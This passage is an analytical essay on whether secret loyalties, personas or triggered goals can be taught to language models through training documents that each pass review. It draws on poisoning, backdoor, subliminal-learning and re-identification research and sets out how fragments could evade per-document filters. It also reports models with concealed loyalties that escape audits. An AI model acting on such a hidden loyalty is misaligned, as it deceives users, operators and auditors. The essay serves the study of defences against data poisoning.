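# Which Hidden Dispositions Can Be Taught to a Language Model Through Individually Harmless Documents

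## The question: a target, its fragments, a reviewer and a learner

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns most of its abilities from the documents its developers train it on, and it can draw conclusions from them that no single document states, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. A developer may therefore check every document, find nothing wrong, and still end up with a model that has a character, a loyalty or an aim that somebody else planned. How far this can go is unsettled. Some lasting tendencies may be taught through documents that each look harmless, while others may need at least one document that reveals the plan.

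### Training and poisoning

Developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. This produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any task. They then refine it in post-training. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, where anyone can publish, while fine-tuning text more often comes from contractors, company staff or other models.

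Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data to change what a model does. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, a standard source of pretraining data. The best-studied result of poisoning is a backdoor, in which the model behaves normally until some feature of the input, called a trigger, switches on another behaviour.

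Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, compare pretraining and fine-tuning from the attacker's side. An outsider can poison pretraining data without any access to the company, but cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Poisoning fine-tuning data usually requires an insider, who can study the filters and write documents that get past them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet fine-tuning data less strictly.

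### Why review goes document by document

The reviewer is the person or program that decides what may enter the training set. At the scale of pretraining, it is nearly always a program, and it nearly always judges documents one at a time. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that data selection "judges each individual document". One well-known set of rules keeps documents of between 50 and 100,000 words whose average word length is 3 to 10 characters; another drops any page with a word from a blocklist. Other filters use a classifier, a small model that scores each document for quality or flags toxic text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) lists classifiers as one of the two most widely used techniques, along with filters that measure how well an existing model predicts the text. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025),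 which describes an English and Indic model, reports sorting documents into low, medium and high quality and training only on the high-quality group.

Filters usually judge documents one at a time, largely because comparing them takes too much computation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) aimed to rank documents by their similarity to a collection of test questions. Comparing every document with every question was intractable, so it used a classifier that needs little computation and scores each document separately. Comparing documents with each other would take far more computation, since a billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs and a conclusion may depend on ten documents rather than two. Some filters do look across the corpus. Xu and colleagues list the removal of near-duplicates and a check of each document's word frequencies against those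 of the whole collection, but neither tests what several different documents imply together.

Developers conventionally review training data by document, but they could choose another unit. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared two ways of removing medical knowledge: filtering out whole documents and filtering out single tokens (words or parts of words). The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, and about 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. Token-level filtering therefore discards less non-medical text and misses less medical text. It doesn't help with conclusions spread over several documents, because a token filter has even less context than a document filter.

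Existing filters are also poor substitutes for a careful reader. Most of them measure quality, and they respond to surface features. Xu and colleagues report that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed one popular classifier's label for about 7% of them. Showing that such a filter misses a hidden aim would therefore prove very little. The harder case, and the one that matters for any guarantee, is a competent reviewer who checks each document for hidden aims.

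### Three kinds of disposition

A disposition is a trained model's lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. A single odd answer is not a disposition, and neither is a stored fact that doesn't affect the model's other behavior.

One kind is a persona, a character that a model can simulate, with its own traits, beliefs and manner. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), models learn patterns of behaviour as well as facts, so they can come to act like different types of people depending on their training content. A harmless example would be a model that answers questions on any topic as an unhurried retired lighthouse keeper who distrusts weather forecasts.

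An allegiance is a tendency to serve the interests of a particular person or organization, called the principal. Most allegiances are open and welcome. For example, a software agent that negotiates the price of a used bicycle for a buyer should keep the buyer's top price from the seller. Models do not do this reliably. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tested 13 leading systems and found that the available remedies involve a tradeoff between leaking information to the other party and refusing needlessly.

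A conditional goal is an aim that a model pursues only when some condition holds. For example, a cooking assistant might steer users towards cheap recipes whenever they mention the end of the month, and otherwise ignore price. The mention is the trigger for this aim, which the assistant can serve by suggesting lentils, halving the cheese or asking what is left in the fridge. The three kinds overlap. The lighthouse keeper may well side with the coastguard, and an allegiance can have a trigger.

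The allegiance that worries researchers most is the secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, apply the term to a model whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The loyalty must also be deliberate, which separates it from a bias that arises by accident. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by a research organisation, sets out the two dimensions along which such loyalties vary:

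- Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty is active. At one end it depends on a narrow trigger that the attacker has defined; at the other the model continuously judges from context whether there is an occasion to act.
- Action-space breadth is how free the model is in choosing its actions, from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal.

If the principal is a café, a model at the narrow end of both dimensions adds the café's name when someone asks for breakfast on one particular street, and does nothing else for it. A model at the broad end looks for chances to help the café in any conversation, whether about parking, birthday plans or local politics, and works out for itself what would help. Banerjee and Aarne call trigger-bound behaviour a "basic backdoor" and reserve "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme for the attacker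 without needing a trigger, which they regard as the gravest long-term threat. The wider usage of Kwon and colleagues is better here because it leaves open whether the narrow and broad variants need the same kind of training documents.

Reviewing the data would matter less if tests of the finished model were dependable. But Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into openly available models, and that these loyalties go undetected in black-box audits, where the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

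### The question stated exactly

Call the disposition that someone wants to produce the target, T. Call the reviewer R. The learner, L, is the model in training, together with its training method and all it already knows. The question is then:

*Is there a set of documents D = {d₁, …, dₙ} such that R passes every dᵢ when judging it alone, and L, trained on D, acquires T?*

A fragment is a document that supplies part of the evidence for T. "Harmless" here means only that R lets the document through, though the word has other senses. To count as having acquired T, L must show it across many situations, and clearly more often than it would have without D. A "no" means that every set of documents capable of teaching T to L contains at least one that R rejects. A "yes" means only that a suitable set exists, and an attacker might still have no practical way of finding it.

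Machine teaching is an earlier, formal version of this question. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the inverse of machine learning, in which the target is known and the task is to find training data that lead a given learner to it. Very few examples can be enough when someone chooses them for a purpose. In the paper's simplest case, a learner must locate a threshold between 0 and 1. It needs on the order of 1,000 randomly drawn examples to come within 0.001 of the right value, or around 10 if it can choose which points to ask about. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just on each side of it.

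Zhu and colleagues treat poisoning as a special case in which the attacker keeps the overall change to the data small to escape notice. When a reviewer checks documents one at a time, the total change can instead be as large as the attacker likes, as long as each document passes on its own.

Whether L can learn T from documents that R passes one at a time depends on how all three are defined. Take a taxi firm that charges 3 euros plus 2 euros per kilometre, and let the documents be its receipts, each with a distance and a fare. T is the tendency to quote fares by this tariff for any trip. R passes every genuine receipt unless the tariff follows from that receipt alone. L fits a straight line to the fares. A receipt for 1 kilometre at 5 euros is consistent with the real tariff, but also with 4 euros plus 1 euro per kilometre, so R passes it. R also passes a receipt for 4 kilometres at 11 euros.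 Only one line runs through both points, so L recovers the tariff and learns T from receipts that each passed review.

If the reviewer already knows about the fixed charge of 3 euros, they can subtract it from any fare and divide by the distance to get the rate, so they reject every receipt. The answer becomes no, although the receipts and the learner have not changed.

With the first reviewer but a different learner, the target can become unteachable. A learner that assumes fares are strictly proportional to distance will estimate about 2.88 euros per kilometre from the same two receipts, and no number of further receipts can teach it a fixed charge. Zhu and colleagues give a subtler case, a learner that shrinks its estimates towards zero. A true data point leaves it with too low a value, so the teacher has to overstate the figure to reach the target, which a reviewer who checks facts would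 not allow.

Finally, if the target is a tariff that the firm does not use, say 4 euros plus 1 euro per kilometre, the answer is again no. The original learner infers the real tariff from any two genuine receipts for different distances, and receipts for a single distance leave it undecided. This holds only if fares are exact. If traffic made them vary around the real tariff's line, someone could select genuine receipts that fit a line with a different slope.

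What a language model learns from a set of documents also depends on the model, though the dependence is much harder to see than with a line through two points. Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoned data which produce a simple bias in one model could produce sophisticated scheming in a more capable successor. If they are right, a reviewer's track record with one generation of models is weak evidence of how well the reviewer will do with the next.

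### A case where every document is revealing

The best-known poisoning result used a quite different kind of document. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

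The finding is solid for simple backdoors in fairly small models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents, so 250 is not an estimate of how many fragments it would take to teach a persona or an allegiance.

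Each of the 250 documents contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then a run of random tokens. Because the trigger and behaviour appeared together, a reviewer who came across any one of these documents could have described the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne point out that sampling and manual inspection become less practical ways of finding such documents as datasets grow, which is true if the sample size is fixed. But a random 1% of the corpus would include at least one of the 250 documents about 92% of the time, however large the corpus. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the documents before the defender inspects them. This advantage depends on the inspector recognising a poisoned document on sight. If the documents are fragments that each pass review, a reviewer who judges them one at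 a time gains nothing by reading all of them instead of 1%. Such sets already exist. In an approach that *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) credits to Betley and colleagues (December 2025), a persona emerges from the cumulative pattern of individually harmless facts.

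## What makes a document harmless

A reviewer can have three quite different grounds for calling a document harmless:

- It is benign. Nothing bad follows if a reader believes it or a model copies it.
- It is unrevealing. It neither names the target nor singles it out.
- It is ordinary. No statistical test can tell it from normal text of the same kind.

A document can be benign, ordinary or unrevealing without being either of the other two. Suppose the target persona is a retired lighthouse keeper. A page that repeats "the assistant is a retired lighthouse keeper" four hundred times is benign, but it names the persona and looks like nothing a person would write. A forum post in which an old keeper tells sailors to ignore gale warnings is ordinary, but it is dangerous and describes the persona accurately. A leaflet that recommends twice the safe dose of a painkiller reveals nothing about the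 persona, but it is dangerous, and if its text is garbled, it isn't ordinary either.

Toxicity filters look for harmful text, and quality filters look for unusual text. Neither checks whether a text reveals the disposition it helps to teach, which would require some idea of what that disposition is. Two lines of experiments show that models can learn things from texts that no reader would find in them.

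### A secret that appears nowhere in the training text

Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, taught language models a secret that was absent from their training data. Their method is meant to help the owner of a dataset find out whether a company has trained a model on it without permission. The owner plants texts that will teach the model something only she can check for. In this paper, it was a secret response of one to ten random tokens to a secret prompt, which was a long string of random tokens.

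Random tokens make the check very reliable. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a model that never saw the planted texts has a 20 in 49,136 chance, or about 0.04%, of ranking a given response token among its 20 most likely continuations. The chance of this happening for all five tokens of a five-token response is about 1 in 10¹⁷.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. For the largest model, the probability of matching this well by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks did not fall noticeably, and in the examples shown, the model gave the secret response only to the secret prompt.

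To test whether the model had assembled the secret from pairs of tokens, the researchers also planted texts that each combined one token of the prompt with one token of the response, among random filler. In the 360-million-parameter model, the probability of getting a result that strong by chance was 10⁻⁴ at best for these texts and 10⁻¹⁴ for the researchers' original texts, so the original texts did more than link pairs of tokens. Planting the secret itself worked best, but a developer can stop a model from repeating text in its training data.

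The planted texts reveal little or nothing about their secrets. The sample printed in the paper shares the words "Hop Walter" with its secret and repeats "fulfil" several times, but these words would mean something only to a reader who already knew the secret. The texts are clearly abnormal, though. The sample is word salad, and when Bouaziz and colleagues ran a standard quality classifier over the planted texts, it rated every one as low quality. A developer using such a filter would have discarded them all without learning what they were for.

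The experiment also taught the model only a fixed response to one exact prompt, which is not a disposition. It therefore shows that a text can teach a model something the text doesn't contain, but leaves open whether a persona or an allegiance could be taught in the same way.

### Number lists that carry a preference

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, then trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers. After training, the student may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when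 asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. They attributed it to shared initialisation, meaning that teacher and student start from the same parameters, according to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). Under suitable conditions, a student that learns to imitate such a teacher on any data moves in the teacher's direction.

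The core of the argument takes a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + εΔ the teacher's, where Δ is the direction of the change that made it love cats and ε is a small number. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about εJΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

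δ = ηεJᵀJΔ.

The step's component along Δ is given by δ·Δ = ηε‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, whatever the input is about. It is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on the output for that input. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that the student's squared distance from the teacher changes by ‖δ‖² − 2εδ·Δ, which is negative when the step is small enough and has a positive component along Δ. The student therefore moves closer to the teacher as a whole, including in the love of cats.

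A toy model shows why this happens. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Its output on number lists is a + b, and its preference for cats is a. In the teacher, a has been raised to 1, so its output on number lists is 1. The student is trained only on that output. Because a and b contribute to it equally, gradient descent raises both equally and stops when each is ½. The student now matches the teacher on number lists and has half its preference for cats. If the student were built differently, so that its preference for cats depended on a third parameter, the same training would leave that preference unchanged.

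The argument covers a single small step and gives its direction but not its size. It neither guarantees nor rules out transfer to students that start from different parameters. Tang and colleagues tested for such transfer in small models, mostly with 160 million parameters. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students ended up preferring the chosen animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When both the starting parameters and the order of the pretraining data differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but for number lists a shared start makes a very large difference.

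Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters, and found that it disappeared when they trained the whole model. But Tang and colleagues obtained transfer while training all the parameters, so LoRA cannot fully explain the effect.

Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's two-sentence default system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in place. At the LoRA setting that worked best, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Because the preference mostly disappears without the prompt, it is a weak example of a disposition, meaning a lasting tendency across many situations.

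### Harmless to whom

A number list from a cat-loving teacher is benign, and no human reader could infer the cats from it. One list may also look ordinary, but many lists together can show unusual number frequencies. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number appeared first in the teacher's lists. They then took lists from an unbiased model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The new lists passed on 40–92% of the original effect in one family of models and 5–36% in another, so in the first family much of the signal was in how often each number occurred. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers across lists removed most of the effect, which suggested that the signal was in their order instead.

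A small change in how often a number appears can be detected only across many lists. Suppose the teacher's preference raises the frequency of some number from 1% to 1.2%. In a list of ten numbers, the expected count goes from 0.10 to 0.12, which nobody could detect. In 10,000 such lists, it goes from 1,000 to 1,200, while chance variation is only about 30. A reviewer who had the unbiased model's frequencies for comparison would easily notice the difference, but not that it had to do with cats.

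The same holds for documents that people can read. Suppose the hidden disposition is loyalty to a café called the Marigold, and the documents are favourable reviews of it. Say the initial odds that someone is promoting the café through training data are 1 to 10,000, and a favourable review is 1.1 times as likely to appear if someone is. One review raises the odds only to 1.1 to 10,000, so no sensible data screener would reject it. But 100 independent reviews multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, which makes promotion more likely than not. A screener can draw that conclusion from the whole set, but not by judging each review separately from the initial odds.

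If a tip has narrowed the possible principals to twenty businesses, the odds for the Marigold start at 1 to 19, and 31 reviews are enough to make it the likely one. A reviewer who must still judge each document separately can use the list more crudely, by rejecting every document that mentions any of the twenty. This discards little data if they are all small cafés, but a great deal if one is a national bank. With number lists, a human reviewer who suspected that the hidden disposition was a love of cats could not use that suspicion, but a program might be able to test it by instructing a copy of the base model to love cats and checking whether this made the lists more probable.

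Even reviewing the whole set of documents may not be enough, because a student can learn from more than text. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote its own training text, a filter screened that text for the animal in question, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. A liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings through those probabilities, which a reviewer of the documents would not see.

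### Classification by compilation

Officials who guard state secrets have argued over the same problem for decades. In the United States, section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets them classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for secrecy and that the items don't already reveal on their own. Under those standards, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do.

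Quist (1991), a classification officer at Oak Ridge, argued against this approach under an earlier order in *Classification of Compilations of Information*. He relied on what classifiers sometimes call the keystone principle, which holds that nobody can divide a secret completely into unclassified parts. If someone cuts up a secret photograph, at least one of the pieces must stay secret. On this view, if a collection of released items reveals a secret, someone misclassified at least one of them.

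Quist assumes an exceptionally well-informed reviewer. Classifiers must suppose that anyone who receives an item is an expert in the field and knows all the related material already released, so they judge each document with the entire set in mind. A filter on pretraining data cannot do this, so Quist's argument does not show that every set of training documents that teaches a target contains one that a reviewer should have rejected.

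Quist also argues that each unclassified item does no damage, so the total damage from any number of them is zero. This fails when items disclose something only in combination, as the two taxi receipts together disclose the tariff. Quist could reply that one of the two should have been secret, but nothing about either receipt shows which.

Quist quotes a 1959 Atomic Energy Commission bulletin that gives the example of production and shipping records that each show a trivial quantity but together disclose an important total. The Commission's remedy was to classify enough of the records that nobody could work out the total from the rest. The equivalent for training data would be to limit how many documents of one kind may enter the set, which requires counting them.

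Under item-by-item rules, people can also request a collection one item at a time. Quist describes *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), in which a reporter requested readiness ratings for all 168 major combat units. An Army regulation then treated any single unit's ratings as unclassified. The trial court ordered the ratings released, noting that different people could have asked for one unit each. The appeals court reversed, accepting among other things that the compilation was more sensitive than its parts. By then the Army had changed its regulation to make even a single unit's ratings confidential.

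American lawyers call the general argument the mosaic theory. David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) judged it "essentially valid" but found that agencies had applied it in unfalsifiable ways. Pozen explained in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of its parts*, that almost any item might become dangerous in the context of others, so the argument "could be extended to apply to pretty much anything", and opponents can hardly rebut a claim about what unknown adversaries might do in unknown ways. In *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, the government used the theory to close an entire category of deportation hearings, and the court agreed while remarking that it could not see the mosaic itself. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, the court examined whether statistics on delayed-notice search warrants would help anyone evade them, and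 ordered the statistics released. That was the only freedom-of-information case Pozen knew of in which the theory had lost.

The objection applies fully to training data, because every document could help teach some hidden disposition. A review of the Marigold café could help teach a model to favor the café, prefer cinnamon or disparage the bakery next door. A developer who rejected every document that might contribute to a hidden disposition would have nothing left to train on.

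### A working definition

A definition of "revealing" has to refer to a particular target, then, and it has to discount the suspicion that any document of the same kind would arouse. The following does both:

*A document is revealing, with respect to a target, if a competent reviewer who reads it alone and has no list of suspected targets (a) could state the target closely enough for someone to test the finished model for it, and (b) would have clearly more reason to suspect that target than an ordinary document of the same kind gives.*

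A "competent" reader is as careful and knowledgeable as a well-read person or a strong language model, but has no inside information about the attacker. This reader is much weaker than Quist's reader, who knows everything already released.

The backdoor documents of Souly and colleagues, which put the trigger next to the gibberish it was meant to produce, satisfy both conditions. A review of the Marigold satisfies (a), because a reader could easily guess that it is meant to promote the café, but not (b). The planted texts in *Winter Soldier* do not satisfy (a), because a reviewer would know that something was wrong with them but could not say what they were for. They are unrevealing even though a quality filter rejects them. Cryptographers can split a secret into pieces that each carry no information about it, but an unrevealing document does not have to meet a standard nearly that strict.

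Two cases are harder to classify. The first is a short story narrated by a retired lighthouse keeper with a low opinion of weather forecasts. It contains the whole persona, and any reviewer could describe it. But fiction has many strongly drawn narrators, and nobody has reason to think this one is intended for a model, so the story is not revealing. The second is the same story narrated by a household AI assistant that talks like a lighthouse keeper. This one probably is revealing, because it attaches the persona to an assistant and few such stories exist. If such stories became common, the same text would no longer be revealing.

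The other example is a memo saying that an assistant should quietly favour one café in a certain town, without naming the café. A reviewer could identify the kind of target but not the principal. If the town has forty cafés, someone can test the finished model on all of them, so the memo is revealing. If the memo instead mentions only "a certain person", who could be anyone alive, no such test is practical, so the memo is unrevealing by this definition, though a reviewer should certainly reject it.

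## How harmless facts jointly single out one target

A memo about "a certain person" doesn't identify anyone, but a few more facts about that person might. Privacy researchers have studied this problem for decades, because hospitals, statistical offices and companies release records without names and hope that nobody can tell whose they are. Linking such a record to its subject is called re-identification. It is the best-measured case of harmless facts that together point to one target, and it gives a first idea of how many fragments it might take to identify one.

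### Three facts about an American

A quasi-identifier is an attribute, such as a birth date or a postcode, that identifies nobody on its own but may do so in combination with others. The term probably goes back to the statistician Tore Dalenius, who wrote in 1986 about finding individuals in anonymous census records. According to *The Role of Quasi-identifiers in k-Anonymity Revisited* (Bettini, Wang and Jajodia, 2006), Dalenius meant a set of values that might pick out one person or a small group. Usage has since drifted, and *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022) points out that some authors apply the term to the whole combination and others to each attribute in it. Applying it to each attribute is more convenient when a reviewer sees the attributes one at a time.

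*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) showed that birth date, sex and ZIP code (the American postcode) can together single out one person. For twenty dollars, Sweeney bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave all three along with each voter's name. Hospital records released without names often contained the same three attributes, so anyone with both files could look for matches. The city had 54,805 voters but 365 × 100 × 2 × 5 = 365,000 possible combinations of birth date, sex and ZIP code, which left many voters with a combination that no other voter shared.

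To cover the whole country, Sweeney used 1990 census counts for each age band in each ZIP code. If a group had no more people than there were possible combinations of birth date and sex, she counted everyone in it as probably unique. For ages 19 to 24, the limit was 365 days × 2 sexes × 6 years = 4,380 people. By this rule, 87% of Americans were identifiable from ZIP code, sex and birth date.

The rule overestimates how many people are unique. Some people must share a combination when there are more people than combinations, but some can also share when there are fewer. If 4,380 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 37% have one to themselves. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, made a better estimate from the number of people of the same sex and age in each ZIP code, assuming that births fall evenly over the year.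 In a group of n such people, the chance that nobody else shares a given person's birthday is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 58% for a group of 200. He estimated that 61% of Americans were unique in 1990 and 63.3% in 2000.

Golle lacked details of Sweeney's method, so he could not explain the gap from her 87%, but he suspected that the census tables were the cause. Her counting rule probably explains much of the gap. The rule also undercounts unique people in the most populated bands, where it counts nobody, but those bands held only 13% of the population.

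Golle's figures also show how suddenly identification can happen. Sex, ZIP code and year of birth single out 0.2% of Americans. Adding the month of birth raises this to 4.2%, and adding the day, which by itself is only a number between 1 and 31, raises it to 63.3%.

### Films, places and fifteen attributes

Film ratings look less like personal data than birth dates and postcodes do, but a few of them can also single out one person's record. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, studied about 100 million ratings that Netflix had published from 480,189 unnamed subscribers. They gave a matching program a few ratings from one subscriber's record, with approximate dates, and checked whether it could find that record. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days, the program singled out 99% of records.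 Two ratings were enough for 68% of records if the dates were accurate to within three days. The program gave more weight to obscure films, since they rule out more people, and declared a match only if the best candidate scored well above the second best.

Almost any single rating matched the rating that hundreds of other subscribers had given the same film. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore argue that a publisher can't sort attributes in advance into those that help to identify people and those that don't, because any attribute can help if somebody happens to know it.

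Movements are just as distinctive. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2013 finding by de Montjoye and colleagues that four points, each a place and a time, single out 95% of the people in mobile-phone datasets. A person is singled out if no one else's trace contains the same four points. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* found that even a large crowd does not hide everyone. With places known to about a square kilometre and times to the hour, the study's lower bound on the risk was 22%, while the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts at most 5%.

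Published data usually cover only part of a population, so a record that matches someone may belong to someone else who was left out. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) examines how much protection this incompleteness gives. Its statistical model learns from a sample how common each attribute is and which attributes go together, then estimates how likely a given record is to be unique in the full population. The paper tests the model on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data. When trained on a 1% sample, the model misestimated the share of unique people by about 4 percentage points on average.

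The best-known result from Rocher and colleagues is that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans. This figure is a model's estimate, calculated for the population of Massachusetts. The researchers also re-examined a famous case in which Sweeney matched a hospital record to William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, by his ZIP code, birth date and sex. They estimated a 58% chance that he was the only person who fitted and a 77% chance that the match was right. The second figure is higher because a guess between two people who fit is still right half the time. If the record had also given his number of children, five, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

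All of these methods need facts arranged in tables. Lermen and colleagues showed that language models can work from ordinary prose. They found 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, summarised each user's posts, and had a language model remove names, links and usernames. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It correctly named 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right.

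In a larger test, the researchers tried to find the forum accounts of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 candidates. At a threshold where 99% of its answers were right, their system found 45.1% of the accounts. A method adapted from the Netflix study found 0.1%. Both tests probably overstate the danger to people who try to hide, because someone who openly links two accounts may not care much about anonymity.

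Lermen and colleagues also matched people's film discussions across different Reddit forums. At 90% precision, their system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

### Counting in bits

A fact that is true of half the candidates carries one bit of information, and a fact that is true of one in four carries two. Suppose the learner knows of a million people and the target is one of them, a particular composer. Picking out the composer takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, which ten independent facts can supply if each is true of one person in four. On average, about one other person (999,999 ÷ 4¹⁰ ≈ 0.95) also fits all ten. If each fact is in a separate document, a reviewer who reads only one document still has 250,000 candidates.

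Twenty bits are therefore not quite enough to single out one target. The chance that nobody else fits is e^(−0.95), or about 39%. By the reasoning that Rocher and colleagues applied to Weld, a guess among those who fit is right about 64% of the time. An eleventh fact of the same kind raises the success rate of the guess to 89%, and a thirteenth raises it to 99%.

But facts are rarely independent. Someone who has written an opera probably also plays the piano, so learning that they play the piano adds little information. If such overlaps reduce each fact from 2 bits to 1.2, ten facts supply only 12 bits and leave 1,000,000 ÷ 2¹² ≈ 244 candidates, and it takes 17 facts to reach 20 bits. This is why Narayanan and Shmatikov warn against multiplying the information in one film by the number of films.

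Correlation between facts can also make them more identifying in combination. Sweeney mentions a Chicago ZIP code that consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. Many Americans were born in 1954, but in 1990 almost none of them lived in that ZIP code.

Adding up the bits in each fact, as if the facts were independent, gives only a rough estimate of how well they single out one person. Cook calculates in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* that ZIP code, sex and birth date together carry 29.7 bits. About 28 bits would pick one person out of the 248 million Americans of 1990. If people were spread evenly over the combinations, about 75% would be unique. Golle's figure for that year is lower, at 61%, partly because people cluster in some ZIP codes and age groups.

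### Rivals and prior odds

Counting candidates treats everyone as equally likely at the start and every fact as certain. Bayes' rule in odds form drops both assumptions. It compares the target T with a rival T′, another explanation that fits the same documents d₁, …, dₙ:

P(T | d₁, …, dₙ) / P(T′ | d₁, …, dₙ) = P(T) / P(T′) × P(d₁ | T) / P(d₁ | T′) × … × P(dₙ | T) / P(dₙ | T′)

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, or how many times more probable the learner considers T than T′ before seeing any documents. Each later fraction is how many times more probable a document is if T is correct than if T′ is, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits of evidence the document contributes against T′. The formula assumes that the documents are independent once the explanation is fixed. If they aren't, each fraction must be conditioned on the earlier documents.

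Suppose the target is the composer Erik Satie, and the main rival is Claude Debussy. Both were French, studied at the Paris Conservatoire, and wrote for the piano. If a document reporting one of these facts is equally probable for either man, its fraction is 1. A thousand such documents multiply the odds by 1¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still 1. Repetition may help the learner remember the fact, but it doesn't help distinguish the two composers.

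If the learner initially considers Debussy eight times as probable as Satie, it needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits of evidence to consider them equally probable. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 in Satie's favour takes another 6.6 bits. One document about Satie's hoard of umbrellas could supply most of this, but a well-read reviewer might guess Satie from it. Ten documents that each report something twice as probable of Satie as of Debussy would turn odds of 1 to 8 into 128 to 1, and none of them would point clearly to anyone.

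A fact that is true of two people can still favor one of them, because the document stating it may be more probable under one explanation than the other. Suppose the learner treats each document as a random pick from everything on record about its subject, and there are 100 facts on record about Satie and 400 about Debussy. Any particular shared fact then has a probability of 1/100 if the subject is Satie and 1/400 if it is Debussy. Each such document favors Satie by a factor of four, or two bits, and two of them more than cancel Debussy's head start. A learner that checks only whether the facts are true of each man can't use them to tell which man is the subject. Language models learn by predicting text, which may bring them closer to the first kind of learner, but nobody can determine by inspecting a model how it weighs such explanations.

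### Tell-tale sets and the teaching dimension

Bayes' rule describes how evidence accumulates, but not whether suitable evidence exists. Dana Angluin answered that question in 1980 for a learner that sees only positive examples, which are members of an unknown set. The learner revises its guess as examples arrive, and it succeeds if it eventually reaches the right set and never changes its guess again. Angluin proved that, for a family of sets that a program can list and check for membership, success is possible exactly when every set L in the family has a tell-tale whose members a program can list. A tell-tale is a finite subset of L such that no other set in the family both contains that subset and lies entirely within L.

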